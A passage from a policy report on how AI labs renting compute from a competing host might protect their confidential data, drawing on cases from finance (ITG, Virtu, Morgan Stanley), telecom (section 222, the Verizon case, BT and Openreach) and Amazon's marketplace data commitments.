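ITG's managers and compliance staff learned of the improper access in December 2010. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Charges Another Dark Pool*, they reprimanded the executive and cut the live feed, and the desk then resumed trading. The desk could still find out which customers were in the pool, and it continued until July 2011. Five years after the desk started, ITG admitted the facts and settled. ITG later paid another $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in a separate SEC case about disclosing customers' trading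 data.

ITG's written ban covered much of what a tenant would ask for in a contract, but it failed because ITG gave the person the ban was meant to restrain authority over both businesses. The support tool was another weak point. A host's engineers also need tools that show what is happening on a tenant's machines, and anyone who can open those tools can see what the barrier is meant to hide.

#### Virtu, Liquidnet and Morgan Stanley

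Virtu Americas traded for itself and carried out orders for large institutions. The SEC sued it in September 2023, alleging that from January 2018 to April 2019 the firm failed to keep its own traders out of a database of customers' orders. The database held customers' names, what they bought or sold, and the price and volume, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Virtu to Pay $2.5 Million in SEC's Client Trade Data Case* (2025) reports the SEC's allegation that "virtually all employees" could see it. Staff allegedly shared a generic user name and password, according to a news-wire report reposted by Tiger Brokers as *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine*.

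In August 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the SEC's case against Virtu Americas. At that hearing, lawyers for both sides agreed that there was no directly relevant precedent on Section 15(g), according to the National Law Review. In December 2025 Virtu accepted a court order and a penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC dropped its other claims, including fraud. Investment Executive's *Court settlement* notes that the SEC had also accused Virtu of falsely telling customers that "information barriers" protected their data, so the settlement left that accusation unresolved.

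Liquidnet, another dark pool operator, settled a case in 2014 over its use of confidential trading information to try to expand its business, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Fines Dark Pool Operator Liquidnet for Misusing Customer Info* (2014). A cloud company that used a lab's customer records to sell its own model would be doing much the same thing.

Morgan Stanley's case, in January 2024, concerned block trades, which are private sales of large amounts of stock. The SEC (2024) found that from 2018 to 2021 the head of the block-trading desk and a subordinate told favored investors about sales that the sellers had asked them to keep secret. The investors bet against the stock and later closed their bets with shares from the sale. This made buying the block less risky for Morgan Stanley.

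The SEC also found that Morgan Stanley had failed to enforce the barrier between that desk and a trading division, so the firm couldn't properly check whether the division had traded on what the desk knew. Investigators need a record of who had the secret and when, and they don't have one if the barrier was badly kept.

| Firm and year of settlement | What the wrong people could see or use | Profits returned | Penalty |
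|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, 2011 | Some completed customer trades, and a better data feed than many customers had | None | $1 million, plus $100,000 from each of two executives |
| Liquidnet, 2014 | Customers' confidential trading information | None | $2 million |
| ITG, 2015 | Live customer orders and customers' identities | About $2.1 million | $18 million |
| Morgan Stanley, 2024 | Coming sales of large blocks of stock | About $138 million | $83 million |
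| Virtu Americas, 2025 | Names, prices and volumes in customers' orders | None | $2.5 million |

ITG paid $20.3 million, including interest, over a desk that had earned about $2.1 million. A firm that cared only about money would have been deterred if it thought the chance of being caught was above about 10 percent. Morgan Stanley paid proportionally much less, about $249 million over gains of roughly $138 million, which raises that threshold to about 55 percent. These figures leave out lost customers, damaged careers and the criminal case against the Morgan Stanley executive.

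### Do barriers hold?

Enforcement cases reveal only the failures that someone found. Economists have looked for undetected ones by checking whether people close to a secret make suspiciously good trades.

In a July 2026 version of their study, Haselmann and colleagues matched the German central bank's loan register with the trades that every bank with a German license reported to the market regulator between 2012 and 2017. They examined about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as profit warnings and mergers, and compared how banks traded the shares of companies they lent to with how they traded other shares.

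To profit from news, a bank has to trade in the right direction both before and after it. A bank that flipped a coin each time would succeed in 25 percent of cases. The banks in the study succeeded in 25.7 percent overall, hardly better than chance. When a bank lent to the company, its success rate was 6.2 percentage points higher around unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2 percent.

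The extra profit was about €400,000 a quarter for each lending relationship. The average lending bank had about 11 of these, so it made roughly €4.4 million extra a quarter. That is a substantial sum, but small enough to go unnoticed among a trading desk's ordinary gains and losses.

Haselmann and colleagues found two patterns that are hard to explain unless banks trade on private information from their borrowers. First, banks had an advantage in trading a borrower's shares only while the loan relationship lasted, whereas knowledge of the borrower's industry would outlast the loan. Second, when a borrower and a company with no ties to the bank jointly announced a deal, the bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the other company's shares in the right direction around the announcement, but it showed no such skill around that company's other news.

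Some of the information may leak through the bank's risk controls. Banking rules require one central team to watch risk across the whole bank, so its members can see information from both sides of the wall. Suppose the trading desk has bet against a company, and the lending side learns that good news is coming. The risk managers can't tell the traders, but they may tighten the desk's limit, and the traders may guess why. The researchers found that banks were more likely to close such wrong-way bets before surprising news about their borrowers. They couldn't observe the communication itself, and they acknowledge that the traders may have heard the news directly.

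The trading patterns also suggest concealment. The advantage disappeared around news that moved a price by more than 10 percent, and almost all the insider-trading prosecutions in the German regulator's annual reports for 2012 to 2017 involved moves of that size. Banks built their profitable positions through many small trades. They also shifted suspicious trades toward exchanges, because in private deals the other side knew the bank's identity and gave it worse prices.

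Other researchers have found leaks through other routes. Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, studied investment institutions that held a company's loans and took part in renegotiating them. Their later trades in the company's stock outperformed both other managers' trades and trades in other stocks by about 5.4 percent a year.

Clients' secrets can also reach traders through brokers, who handle other people's orders. *Inside Brokers* (Li, Mukherjee and Sen, 2021) identified the broker that each company's executives used for their own share trades. It found that fund managers affiliated with that broker traded the company's stock more profitably than their peers, and that the broker's analysts forecast the company's earnings more accurately. A 2017 draft of the paper put the gain in accuracy at 10 to 20 percent. Di Maggio, Franzoni and colleagues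 (2019) found that after a large informed trade, other clients of the same broker were more likely to make similar trades and earned about twice their usual returns on them.

A leaked order can cost the client money. *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues, 2019) found that when funds had to sell large holdings quickly, other clients of the same brokers tended to trade against them, which raised the funds' selling costs by 40 percent. Individual staff may profit too, since *The Other Insiders* (Berkman, Koch and colleagues, 2023) found that brokers, analysts and fund managers did better than ordinary investors when they traded for themselves, especially just before important news.

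In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, however, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) found little sign in broker-level trading records that investment banks' clients profited from the banks' work on takeovers, share offerings and loans. They argued that earlier findings of leaks often rested on less detailed data, typically holdings reported once a quarter. Lee, Nathan and Wang studied banking groups that manage funds, run brokerages and invest for themselves, and concluded that regulation has a "remarkable" capacity to control the flow of information between firms in the same group, in crises as well as in normal times.

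These findings conflict less than they seem to. Griffin and colleagues looked mainly at what banks' clients did, while Haselmann and colleagues looked at the banks' own trading and had trade-by-trade records, so the complaint about coarse data doesn't apply to them. The German results may also partly reflect the unusually close ties between German companies and their main banks. Barriers probably stop a great deal of misuse, but a firm with a strong reason to use a secret can still make small gains from it that regulators rarely notice.

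Moving the competing business into a subsidiary may not be enough to protect clients' secrets. Since July 2016, German law has required banks with large trading operations to move trading for their own account into a separate company. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the change. But the law had many exceptions and kept risk management central, so this was a weak test of real separation. Telecom regulators have sometimes demanded a stricter split between a carrier's network and its retail arm.

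### A barrier inside an AI host

A company that rents machines to a rival lab and also trains its own models could copy most of what banks do to keep clients' secrets from their traders. The table shows how each part might work.

| Part of a bank's barrier | Equivalent at a host | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff and premises | Different teams run tenants' machines and develop models | The same specialists may build large clusters for both |
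| Need-to-know access | Only the staff who serve a tenant can open its telemetry, bills and support records | Planning and finance teams need some of the same data |
| Watch and restricted lists | A list of tenants' projects that model developers may not ask about | The host can't ban its developers from a whole field of research |
| Approved crossings | A logged approval when a model developer helps to fix a tenant's fault | The developer may remember a useful method for years |
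| Trade surveillance | No close equivalent | A borrowed idea leaves no dated record of its use |
| Record-keeping | Logs of who opened a tenant's records, which an outsider can inspect | The host owns the logs |

A barrier would mainly reduce the number of model developers who can see a tenant's information. It wouldn't hide anything from the technicians and engineers who run the machines, and it would do little to restrict senior executives. Elon Musk runs all of SpaceX, including the part that develops Grok, so he would oversee both sides of any barrier the company set up. The same is true of the chief executives of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A barrier also wouldn't cover anything Microsoft is entitled to use under its license to OpenAI's technology.

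Capacity planning at a host could leak secrets in the same way as risk management at a bank. A planner has to divide chips between tenants and the host's own projects. If the planner tells the host's model team that it can't have 20,000 chips back until June because a tenant has extended its booking, the team learns something about a rival's next training run. No file has been shared, and the planner may not notice the leak.

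Restrictions on staff may also need to last longer at AI labs than at banks. A trader who learns about a merger cannot trade the shares until the announcement, which usually comes within months, but a training method might stay valuable and secret for years. A host that lent a model developer to a tenant for a week would have to keep that person off similar research for much longer, and few companies would want to do that with a scarce specialist.

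The biggest difference between banks and AI hosts is how easily misuse of a secret can be detected. Trading records show who bought or sold a company's shares and when, so a compliance officer can compare them with the dates of a secret merger involving that company. Haselmann and colleagues were able to do the same years later, using millions of records. But if a researcher at a host hears how a tenant solved a problem and then tries something similar, there may be no record.

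A bank's compliance staff can watch for trades in a company's shares because they know about its planned merger. A host's compliance staff would likewise need to know a tenant's method to recognize it in their colleagues' work, and no tenant would want to explain it to them.

Monitoring at a host therefore has to focus on access. The logs can show whether someone who develops models opened a tenant's support tickets, asked for its power readings or entered its part of the building. Weights are the easiest secret to monitor, because a copy is a very large file that has to be stored on some machine. Usage data is the next easiest, since sales and product teams usually look it up in systems that can log each search, while access logs help least in protecting methods.

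The SEC can inspect a trading venue without waiting for a complaint, and it can punish a weak barrier between clients' secrets and traders without proving that anyone profited. The rules on these barriers apply to brokers, advisers and trading venues, but not to companies that rent out computers. A lab that rents a competitor's computers can try to get the same protection by contract, but it would have to enforce the contract itself.

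### What a host's promise of separation is worth

Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX could say publicly that it keeps its cloud staff apart from its model developers, but a tenant should read any such statement closely. The SEC said Virtu repeatedly promised customers "systemic separation between business groups" while almost any employee could allegedly open the database. A useful statement would name the departments on each side and the executives above them, cover telemetry, billing and support records as well as customer content, and give an outside auditor's results. It would also need to cover sales data on rivals' models, because FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had used such data in business decisions.

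SpaceX would probably find separation harder than the big cloud companies, which have sold computing to outsiders for many years. The Information has described SpaceX's AI unit as having become a cloud business, so the people who rent out the machines seem to work in the same unit as the people who develop Grok. Grok and Anthropic share Colossus II, so a barrier there would have to divide a single site and probably a single team of engineers.

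Inspectors working inside the host could check such a barrier. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks for the government. Similar inspectors at a host could check who had opened a tenant's records, interview staff who had moved between teams, and attend capacity meetings.

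The comparison has limits. Government examiners have legal powers and answer to the public, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. METR's staff also examine Anthropic's own safety, while an inspector at a host would protect one company's secrets from another and see confidential information from both. The host would have to accept an inspector it couldn't dismiss, and the tenant would have to trust the inspector with a description of what to look for.

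Anthropic may be able to get an inspector admitted because it supplies about a third of SpaceX's revenue, which gives it more influence over its host than most tenants have. A smaller lab probably couldn't do this on its own, but several tenants of the same host could pay for an inspector together. An inspector would still be much more likely to catch careless or repeated access than a single remark between two engineers.

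## What may a telecom carrier do with data from a rival that uses its network?

A phone company can't connect a line without knowing whose line it is, so telecom regulators let the company have that information and limit what it may do with it. Banks, by contrast, try to keep a client's secret from reaching the wrong department.

Telecom faced this problem early because many new phone companies began by using a competitor's network. The United States opened local phone service to competition in 1996. A new carrier couldn't run a wire to every house, so it leased lines from the incumbent, the established carrier that owned them, or bought phone service wholesale and resold it under its own name. From each order, the incumbent learned which household was leaving and when. A batch of orders from one town also suggested where the new carrier planned to expand. Even rivals with their own wires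 needed the incumbent to transfer a customer's phone number.

### What section 222 forbids

The same 1996 law added section 222 to the Communications Act, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces. Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 222* (2021) requires every telecommunications carrier to protect the confidential information of customers, equipment makers and other carriers, including carriers that resell its service.

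Under subsection (b), a carrier that gets confidential information from another carrier in order to provide a telecommunications service may use it only for that purpose and "shall not use such information for its own marketing efforts". Unlike many confidentiality promises, this restricts use inside the company as well as disclosure outside it.

Subsection (c) covers customer records. Unless the customer approves or the law requires otherwise, a carrier may use records that identify a customer only to provide the service that generated the records, or something that service needs. The definition of customer records covers the quantity, technical configuration, type, destination, location and amount of use of a service, along with the information in phone bills. The subsection therefore protects facts about how people use the phone, even though those facts don't show what callers said. Carriers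 can still use the records to send bills, stop fraud and help emergency services.

The rules are looser for aggregate data, which describes a group of customers with identities and individual characteristics removed. But a local phone company that uses this data for other purposes must also give it to competitors who ask, on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.

### Verizon's offers to departing customers

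Verizon California, an incumbent phone company, was losing customers to cable companies. When a customer switched, the new provider sent Verizon a request to transfer the phone number. Verizon used these requests to contact departing customers and offer them incentives to stay before the transfer went through. It had about four days to do this, according to Next TV's *Verizon Suffers Court Setback*.

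Three cable companies, Bright House Networks, Comcast and Time Warner Cable, complained to the FCC about Verizon. In June 2008 the commissioners rejected their own Enforcement Bureau's recommendation, found that Verizon was violating section 222(b), and ordered it to stop (*Bright House Networks, LLC, et al. v. Verizon California, Inc., et al*, 2008). The chairman dissented. Verizon challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, whose February 2009 ruling, *Verizon California, Inc. v. FCC*, sets out the arguments.

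The court first had to decide whether the transfer requests contained anything confidential, since Verizon already knew its own customers' names and numbers. The judges agreed with the FCC that the requests did. Verizon learned from each request that a competitor had just won the customer, and the competitor disclosed this only because it had no other way to get the number moved.

The case depended mostly on a few words in section 222(b), which covers information that a carrier receives "for purposes of providing any telecommunications service". Verizon argued that this meant service provided by the carrier receiving the information, so the ban didn't apply because Verizon wasn't going to provide the new service. The FCC argued that the words also covered service provided by the carrier that sent the information.

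The court admitted that Verizon's reading was the first that came to mind. If Joe receives information from Mary "for purposes of drafting a brief", most people would expect Joe to do the drafting. But the judges could imagine contexts in which Mary would do it, and they accepted the FCC's reading for two reasons. First, the FCC had already applied section 222(b) this way in its rules against "slamming", the practice of switching customers to a new carrier without their permission. Second, Verizon's reading would have protected rivals that leased or resold Verizon's lines but not rivals that had built their own networks, which was odd because the 1996 law was meant above all to encourage companies to build them.

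Verizon also argued that the order violated its right to free speech. It submitted a study, which the FCC had not discussed, that put the benefit of its offers to phone customers at $75 million to $79 million over five years. The judges conceded that the order restrained competition, although the FCC had defended a similar rule as a way to promote it. They upheld the order for a different reason, which they called the "two-masters" problem. A company that is supposed to complete a transfer promptly shouldn't also have a reason to prevent it. Both sides agreed that Verizon did not make a practice of delaying transfers, but there was evidence that mixing marketing with the transfer process had caused unnecessary errors.

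Verizon's last argument was that the companies handling calls for Comcast and Bright House weren't telecommunications carriers, because they served only their own affiliates. The judges found this a closer question, but accepted the FCC's evidence. The companies had certified that they would serve all similar customers equally, they held state certificates, and Verizon had signed a kind of connection agreement with them that it owed only to carriers. The court ruled against Verizon on every point.

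The FCC's order covered only the short period of the transfer. Next TV's *Court Upholds FCC Customer Retention Order Vs. Verizon* reports Commissioner Robert McDowell's point that a carrier could still market to customers before they ordered the switch and try to win them back afterwards. The ruling that upheld the order relied on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. It left earlier rulings in place, but a court considering the same words for the first time today might well prefer the more obvious reading.

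The dispute over wording matters less for companies in an AI tenant's position, because even on Verizon's reading, section 222(b) protects a rival that leases the incumbent's equipment.

### The European rule on access negotiations

European law protects the information a company gives a network owner when negotiating access. The rule dates from 2002 and is now in Article 60 of the European Electronic Communications Code (*Directive (EU) 2018/1972*). Member states must require companies to use information they receive from another company "before, during or after" access negotiations only for the purpose for which it was supplied. The recipient may not pass it to anyone who could gain a competitive advantage from it, "in particular other departments, subsidiaries or partners". Member states may also provide for neutral intermediaries to conduct the negotiations where competition requires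 it.

This rule goes further than section 222(b) in one respect, because it expressly bans passing the information to another department. A network owner that complies needs barriers between departments much like those in a bank. The rule also covers a company that explains its plans when asking for access and is turned down. AI labs disclose a great deal at that stage, since a host asked for 300 megawatts by a certain month can guess roughly what the lab intends to train or sell.

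Article 60 is part of a directive, so its effect in practice depends on each country's law and regulator. The European Commission has proposed replacing the code with a single regulation, the Digital Networks Act.

### BT and Openreach

A stricter approach is to separate the network from the business that competes on it. In Britain, BT owned the local lines that rival broadband companies needed, and it also sold broadband. In 2005 BT gave undertakings to the communications regulator, Ofcom, under the Enterprise Act 2002. These made Openreach, which runs the local network, a separate division of BT that had to treat rivals and BT's own retail business equally.

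According to ISPreview's *Ofcom Publishes 2025 UK Report on Openreach’s Independence* (2025), Ofcom reviewed the arrangement after a decade and concluded in 2016 that Openreach still had an "incentive to make decisions in the interests of BT" and that BT had not consulted rivals enough about investments that affected them. There were rules about equal treatment, but Openreach's managers worked for BT.

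In March 2017 BT offered further commitments, under which Openreach would become a distinct company, still owned by BT but with its own board, staff and strategy. About 32,000 employees were to move to it. BT kept ownership of the network but gave Openreach control over it by contract. The changes took about a year and a half, and Ofcom released BT from the 2005 undertakings in October 2018 (Ofcom, *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach*, 2017). Openreach was still a legally separate company within BT in November 2026 (Jackson, *Openreach Chairman Mike McTighe steps down as UK Board gets reshuffled*, 2026).

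Under the commitments listed by Ofcom (2017), BT Group's chief executive and chief financial officer may not see Openreach customers' confidential information without the customers' consent. Some brokerage firms' information barriers had a gap for executives this senior. BT also proposed a confidential phase for consultations on large investments, in which Openreach could discuss its plans with customers while mostly keeping those plans from the rest of the group.

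Two internal offices check compliance, one at Openreach and one at BT. They report breaches to Ofcom, which has its own Openreach Monitoring Unit and publishes its findings. In the year covered by Ofcom's *Openreach Monitoring Report* (2024), each office reported two trivial breaches in which staff had wrongly shared customers' confidential information. BT's office also reported a serious breach, in which BT had ordered and installed cables in an exchange without using the proper Openreach product. Ofcom concluded that nobody had intended to break the commitments and that no other provider had gained or lost by it.

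The 2025 findings were similar. ISPreview reports that Ofcom found few breaches, all low-risk and promptly corrected, and opened no new investigations. Industry critics raised no specific concerns about whether the commitments worked overall, although some objected to particular Openreach decisions.

This is a better record than the trading venues had, but it rests largely on what BT and Openreach reported about themselves. Both companies define a trivial breach as a technical one that usually has little or no effect on other providers, and their example is sharing information inside BT with people who shouldn't have access. But outsiders can't easily see the effect of such a leak. An employee who reads a rival's order book might use it months later in a pricing decision, and neither office would necessarily connect the two.

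The separation has also needed constant maintenance. Ofcom reported in 2023 that staff changes and new computer systems had led to occasional breaches. In 2024 BT found that the commitments' wording on separate computer systems didn't fit cloud computing, and asked to update it. BT's *Commitments Bulletin No 30* describes another change that was needed before the group could bring in a shared financial planning system in January 2026. An AI host would need to give capacity planning the same attention.

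### What happened to the FCC's fines

Section 222 is useful only if the FCC can punish carriers that ignore it. The largest recent test of that power concerned phone users' locations. Carriers know roughly where each customer is because mobile phones regularly contact nearby cell sites. Until 2019, AT&T and Verizon sold this location data through intermediaries to companies offering services such as roadside assistance.

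News reports in 2018 revealed that outsiders had abused the system. A company called Securus used the data to let law enforcement officers find people. Officers were supposed to upload a warrant or other authorization first, but a Missouri sheriff obtained locations after uploading irrelevant material, according to the reports described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026).

The FCC found that the carriers had failed to protect the data as section 222 and its own rules required. In 2024 it ordered T-Mobile to pay about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). AT&T's fine equaled less than five hours of its revenue, which is more than $100 billion a year.

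All four carriers paid and then challenged the fines, arguing that the FCC had punished them without a jury trial. One appeals court agreed with AT&T and canceled its fine, while two others upheld the fines on Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint. On June 4, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, but on grounds that make its fines less threatening. The justices held that an FCC fine doesn't violate the right to a jury because it creates no duty to pay. A carrier can refuse to pay without owing interest or facing a penalty. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury.

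The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now decline to pay FCC fines and wait to see whether the government sues. It also notes that the FCC would then depend on the Justice Department, which may have other priorities. Companies still have reasons to settle, including legal costs and their reputation with the FCC.

The carriers' location sales became public in 2018, and the last court ruled in 2026. The FCC handled Verizon's marketing much faster. Its Enforcement Bureau made its recommendation in April 2008, the commissioners ordered Verizon to stop in June, and the court upheld the order in February 2009. Verizon's conduct was easy to establish, and the cable companies wanted the FCC to end it, not to collect money. The 2026 ruling concerned only fines, so it doesn't weaken orders to stop. A lab whose host was using its data would probably care much more about getting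 such an order quickly than about a fine paid to the government years later.

### Would the same rules work for AI hosts?

A rule based on purpose would suit AI hosting well in some ways. A host needs telemetry and billing records, and a rule like section 222 would let it use them to run the service but for little else. The section's definition of customer records also closely matches the data a host collects.

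| Records that section 222 protects | Closest equivalent at an AI host |
|---|---|
| Quantity and amount of use | Number of chips rented, and how busy they are |
| Technical configuration | How the tenant has connected and divided up the machines |
| Type of service | Whole machines or a managed service |
| Destination and location | Which data center does the work, and where its traffic goes |
| Information in bills | Bills and support charges |

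Such a rule would cover these records, which cloud contracts tend not to do fully. The host couldn't claim a measurement as its own just because its equipment took it. The Verizon court's reasoning about confidential information would also help a tenant. SpaceX knows how many chips it rents to Anthropic, as Verizon knew its customers' names, but the fact that a long training run has just ended is Anthropic's information.

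The provision on aggregate data would need to change. A cloud company with thousands of customers could reasonably publish total usage of its AI models, and labs would benefit from seeing the same figures as the host's own sales team. But if a host has only a few tenants, even a total reveals information about each of them. For example, a figure for all of SpaceX's rented chips would reveal a good deal about Anthropic.

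Such a rule would not change which technicians and planners can see the tenant's information, and anyone tempted to read weights or code could still do so. The telecom rules limit what a company does with knowledge it can't avoid having, so they fit usage data much better than they fit weights.

Whether anyone would notice a violation depends on what the host did. Verizon had to contact customers to win them back, and any of them could tell the new provider about the offer. It would be almost as noticeable if a cloud company saw a large customer switch to Claude on its platform and immediately offered that customer a discount on the cloud company's own model. The customer might mention the offer to Anthropic, and a few such reports would show a pattern.

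A host could use the same records to decide what size of model to build or when to release it. The wording of section 222(b) would probably cover this, since it limits the receiving carrier to the original purpose and mentions marketing only as an example of what is forbidden. The Verizon case didn't test this because it was about marketing. Since the host would contact nobody, a regulator would have to inspect its internal records to detect the use, much as the SEC inspects trading venues.

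Telecom also has institutions that AI hosting lacks, since carriers hold certificates and report to regulators that handle complaints every year. No comparable rule is known to bind AI hosts. Section 222 applies only to telecommunications carriers, and Article 60 only to companies that negotiate access to communications networks. The EU's Digital Markets Act, covered in the next section, restricts how the largest platforms use their business customers' data. A new rule for AI would first have to define who counts as a host. Even in telecom, the Verizon court found that the closest question in the case was whether two companies counted as carriers. AI hosting has harder cases, such as Microsoft renting capacity from another company and reselling it to a lab.

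The most important difference for a tenant may be that an incumbent phone company had to deal with its rivals. Verizon was legally required to connect with the cable companies' carriers, so they could complain to the FCC without losing the connection. SpaceX has no such duty to Anthropic and will soon be able to end the agreements on notice, so Anthropic might hesitate to complain. A ban on misusing tenants' data would therefore need some protection against retaliation, such as a minimum period after a complaint when the host couldn't remove the tenant.

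Full separation on the Openreach model would go further. A host's data centers would belong to a company with its own board, and the host's model developers would buy computing from it on the same terms as outside labs. The large cloud companies would resist losing control of the chips their own models need, and SpaceX would have to split up Colossus II. Separation would also be slow. Britain took 13 years to go from the 2005 undertakings to a legally separate Openreach, while the largest AI hosting contracts last three to ten years.

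A tenant could ask its host for some of these terms without a new law. The host would use all measurements of the tenant's work only to run the service, keep them from named departments, and report every breach to the tenant, including trivial ones. The tenant could also ask for the Openreach rule that the group's chief executive may not see a customer's confidential information without consent. If Anthropic asked this of SpaceX, the rule would apply to Elon Musk, who also directs the work on Grok. He might well refuse, and if he agreed, Anthropic would have no regulator like Ofcom to check that he complied.

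## What have competition cases done about marketplaces that use sellers' data?

Anthropic has no telecom regulator to complain to if a host misuses its data, but competition authorities have dealt with similar complaints about online marketplaces. Their main target has been Amazon, which runs a store for independent sellers, records what each of them sells, and sells its own goods next to theirs. Amazon does much the same in AI when it offers Claude on Bedrock alongside its own Nova models.

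### Two complaints about one store

An independent seller who launches a new product risks finding that it doesn't sell. A marketplace operator that can see every order can wait for a product to succeed and then sell something similar, already knowing the demand and the price. Sellers complained to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Amazon could do this, and that it could also find their suppliers and use the prices the sellers paid to demand discounts, according to the CMA's *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023).

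Sellers also complained about self-preferencing, in which a platform favors its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. Amazon usually gives one offer for each product the prominent "Buy Now" button, known as the Buy Box, and more than 75 percent of UK purchases on Amazon go through it. In 2021, when Amazon and an independent seller both qualified for the button, Amazon's own offer got it more than 80 percent of the time. Better prices and faster delivery might explain some of that, but the CMA suspected that the selection process was unfair.

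A platform can favor its own products without using sellers' data, and it can use their data without favoring its own products. Google's best-known European case was only about ranking. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping service above competing ones in search results. In AI, a cloud company that lists its own model above Claude, or keeps scarce chips for itself, may reduce Anthropic's sales without learning anything about Claude. A cloud company with a neutral catalog could still study Claude's sales records before pricing its own model. Only the rules on data use protect a tenant's secrets, although authorities have often negotiated them together with rules against favoring a platform's own products.

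### The European case against Amazon

The Commission opened its investigation into Amazon's use of sellers' data in July 2019. The same month, an Amazon lawyer told a US House committee that the company did not use individual sellers' data when deciding which own-brand products to launch.

The Wall Street Journal cast doubt on that in April 2020. It reported, based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees of Amazon's own-brand business, that staff had used sellers' data to develop competing products. In one example, staff studied the sales of an independent seller's popular car-trunk organizer, and Amazon later launched its own trunk organizers. Former employees also said staff could get around the company's policy by asking for the total sales of a group of sellers. If one seller accounted for nearly all of those sales, the total showed roughly how much that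 seller had sold.

Amazon replied that it strictly prohibited staff from using non-public data about individual sellers in this way, and opened an internal investigation. That July its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, told the House committee that he couldn't guarantee nobody had ever broken the policy. Amazon also defended the use of store data in general, arguing in its *Response to House Judiciary Committee letter on seller data* that Walmart, Target, Costco and other chains use such data to develop their own brands, and that anyone can see competing products, prices and bestseller lists on its site. However, a bestseller list doesn't show a seller's costs, stock or refunds.

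In November 2020 the Commission sent Amazon a statement of objections, which sets out formal charges that a company can answer before any decision. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022), the Commission's preliminary view was that Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in France and Germany, and that its reliance on sellers' non-public data distorted competition. Dominance was essential to the case because EU competition law forbids companies to abuse a dominant position and leaves smaller companies much freer. On the same day, the Commission opened a separate case about the Buy Box and Prime, Amazon's paid membership program.

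Amazon settled both cases in December 2022 by offering commitments, which the Commission made legally binding without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible, said Amazon's retail business had used data from 800,000 active EU sellers to decide which products to launch, what to charge, which suppliers to choose and how to manage its stock. She compared the data commitment to creating a "data silo", in remarks republished in IEU Monitoring's *EU Commission accepts commitments by Amazon* (2022).

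Under the commitment, the retail business may not use non-public data about one seller or many. The ban covers sales, revenues, shipments, prices, performance and customer visits, and it applies to automated tools as well as employees. It lasts five years, and some of the promises about the Buy Box and Prime last seven.

An independent trustee monitors Amazon's compliance under the Commission's supervision, and sellers can complain through a central system. If Amazon breaks its promises, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover without first proving a breach of competition law. Amazon said it could still run its store efficiently.

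### The British version

The CMA opened its own case in July 2022 and accepted similar commitments in November 2023, again without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. The UK commitments are a useful model for a hosting contract because they define which decisions, staff and systems the ban covers.

Amazon may not use sellers' non-public data to decide which products to offer, which suppliers to use and on what terms, when to start or stop buying a product, how much to stock, or what to charge. The ban applies to employees who take an active part in those decisions and to any software that makes them automatically. Other staff may use the data to run the site's search, prevent fraud, deliver orders and improve the store, as long as this doesn't put sellers at a disadvantage against Amazon's own retail business.

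Aggregate and anonymized figures count as sellers' data, which closes the gap the Journal's sources described. Amazon may use totals for whole product categories to monitor the store. It may also use data it gives established sellers for free, at the same level of detail and in a form they can use immediately. US telecom law has a similar rule for phone companies' aggregate data.

Amazon pays the trustee, but the CMA must approve the appointment. The trustee must hire a technical expert, and neither may work for Amazon or one of its competitors during the job or for a year afterwards. A tenant could ask for the same restriction on any inspector at its host. The trustee may examine Amazon's algorithms, databases, documents and staff as far as its duties require, and reports to the CMA every six months. Amazon must report any breach to the trustee within seven days of learning about it.

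In February 2024 the CMA approved Alcis Advisers, a Berlin firm, as trustee, according to the CMA's *Investigation into Amazon’s Marketplace*. The UK commitments run until June 20, 2028. The EU's data commitment probably ends at the same time, because Amazon had until June 2023 to carry it out.

### What the commitments changed

There is little public evidence that the data commitments changed Amazon's behavior. The trustee reports to the CMA, whose case page records the trustee's appointment but none of its findings. Sellers can partly check the Buy Box remedy by comparing prices and seeing which offer gets the button, but they can't see whether Amazon's retail buyers have looked at their sales data.

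Economists would also find the commitment's effect hard to measure. If Amazon launched fewer copies of successful products after 2023, it might have obeyed the commitment or lost interest in own-brand goods. If it launched just as many, it might still have obeyed, with its staff choosing products from the public bestseller lists.

In a similar case in November 2024, the European Commission fined Meta €798 million, partly because its terms allowed it to use data from advertisers on Facebook and Instagram to benefit Facebook Marketplace, its classified ads service. The fine also covered Meta's practice of tying Marketplace to Facebook, so it doesn't show how large a fine for the misuse of data alone would have been. Meta said it would appeal.

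### The American case

US authorities have done less about the use of sellers' data. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, mainly over other conduct. They allege that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, in effect makes sellers buy its delivery services for their goods to qualify for Prime, and favors its own products in search results. In 2024 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, and the court later scheduled the trial for February 2027. The FTC could win on all these points without changing what Amazon's staff may do with sellers' data.

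The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have banned the largest platforms from using business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in January 2022, but the full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

### Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act

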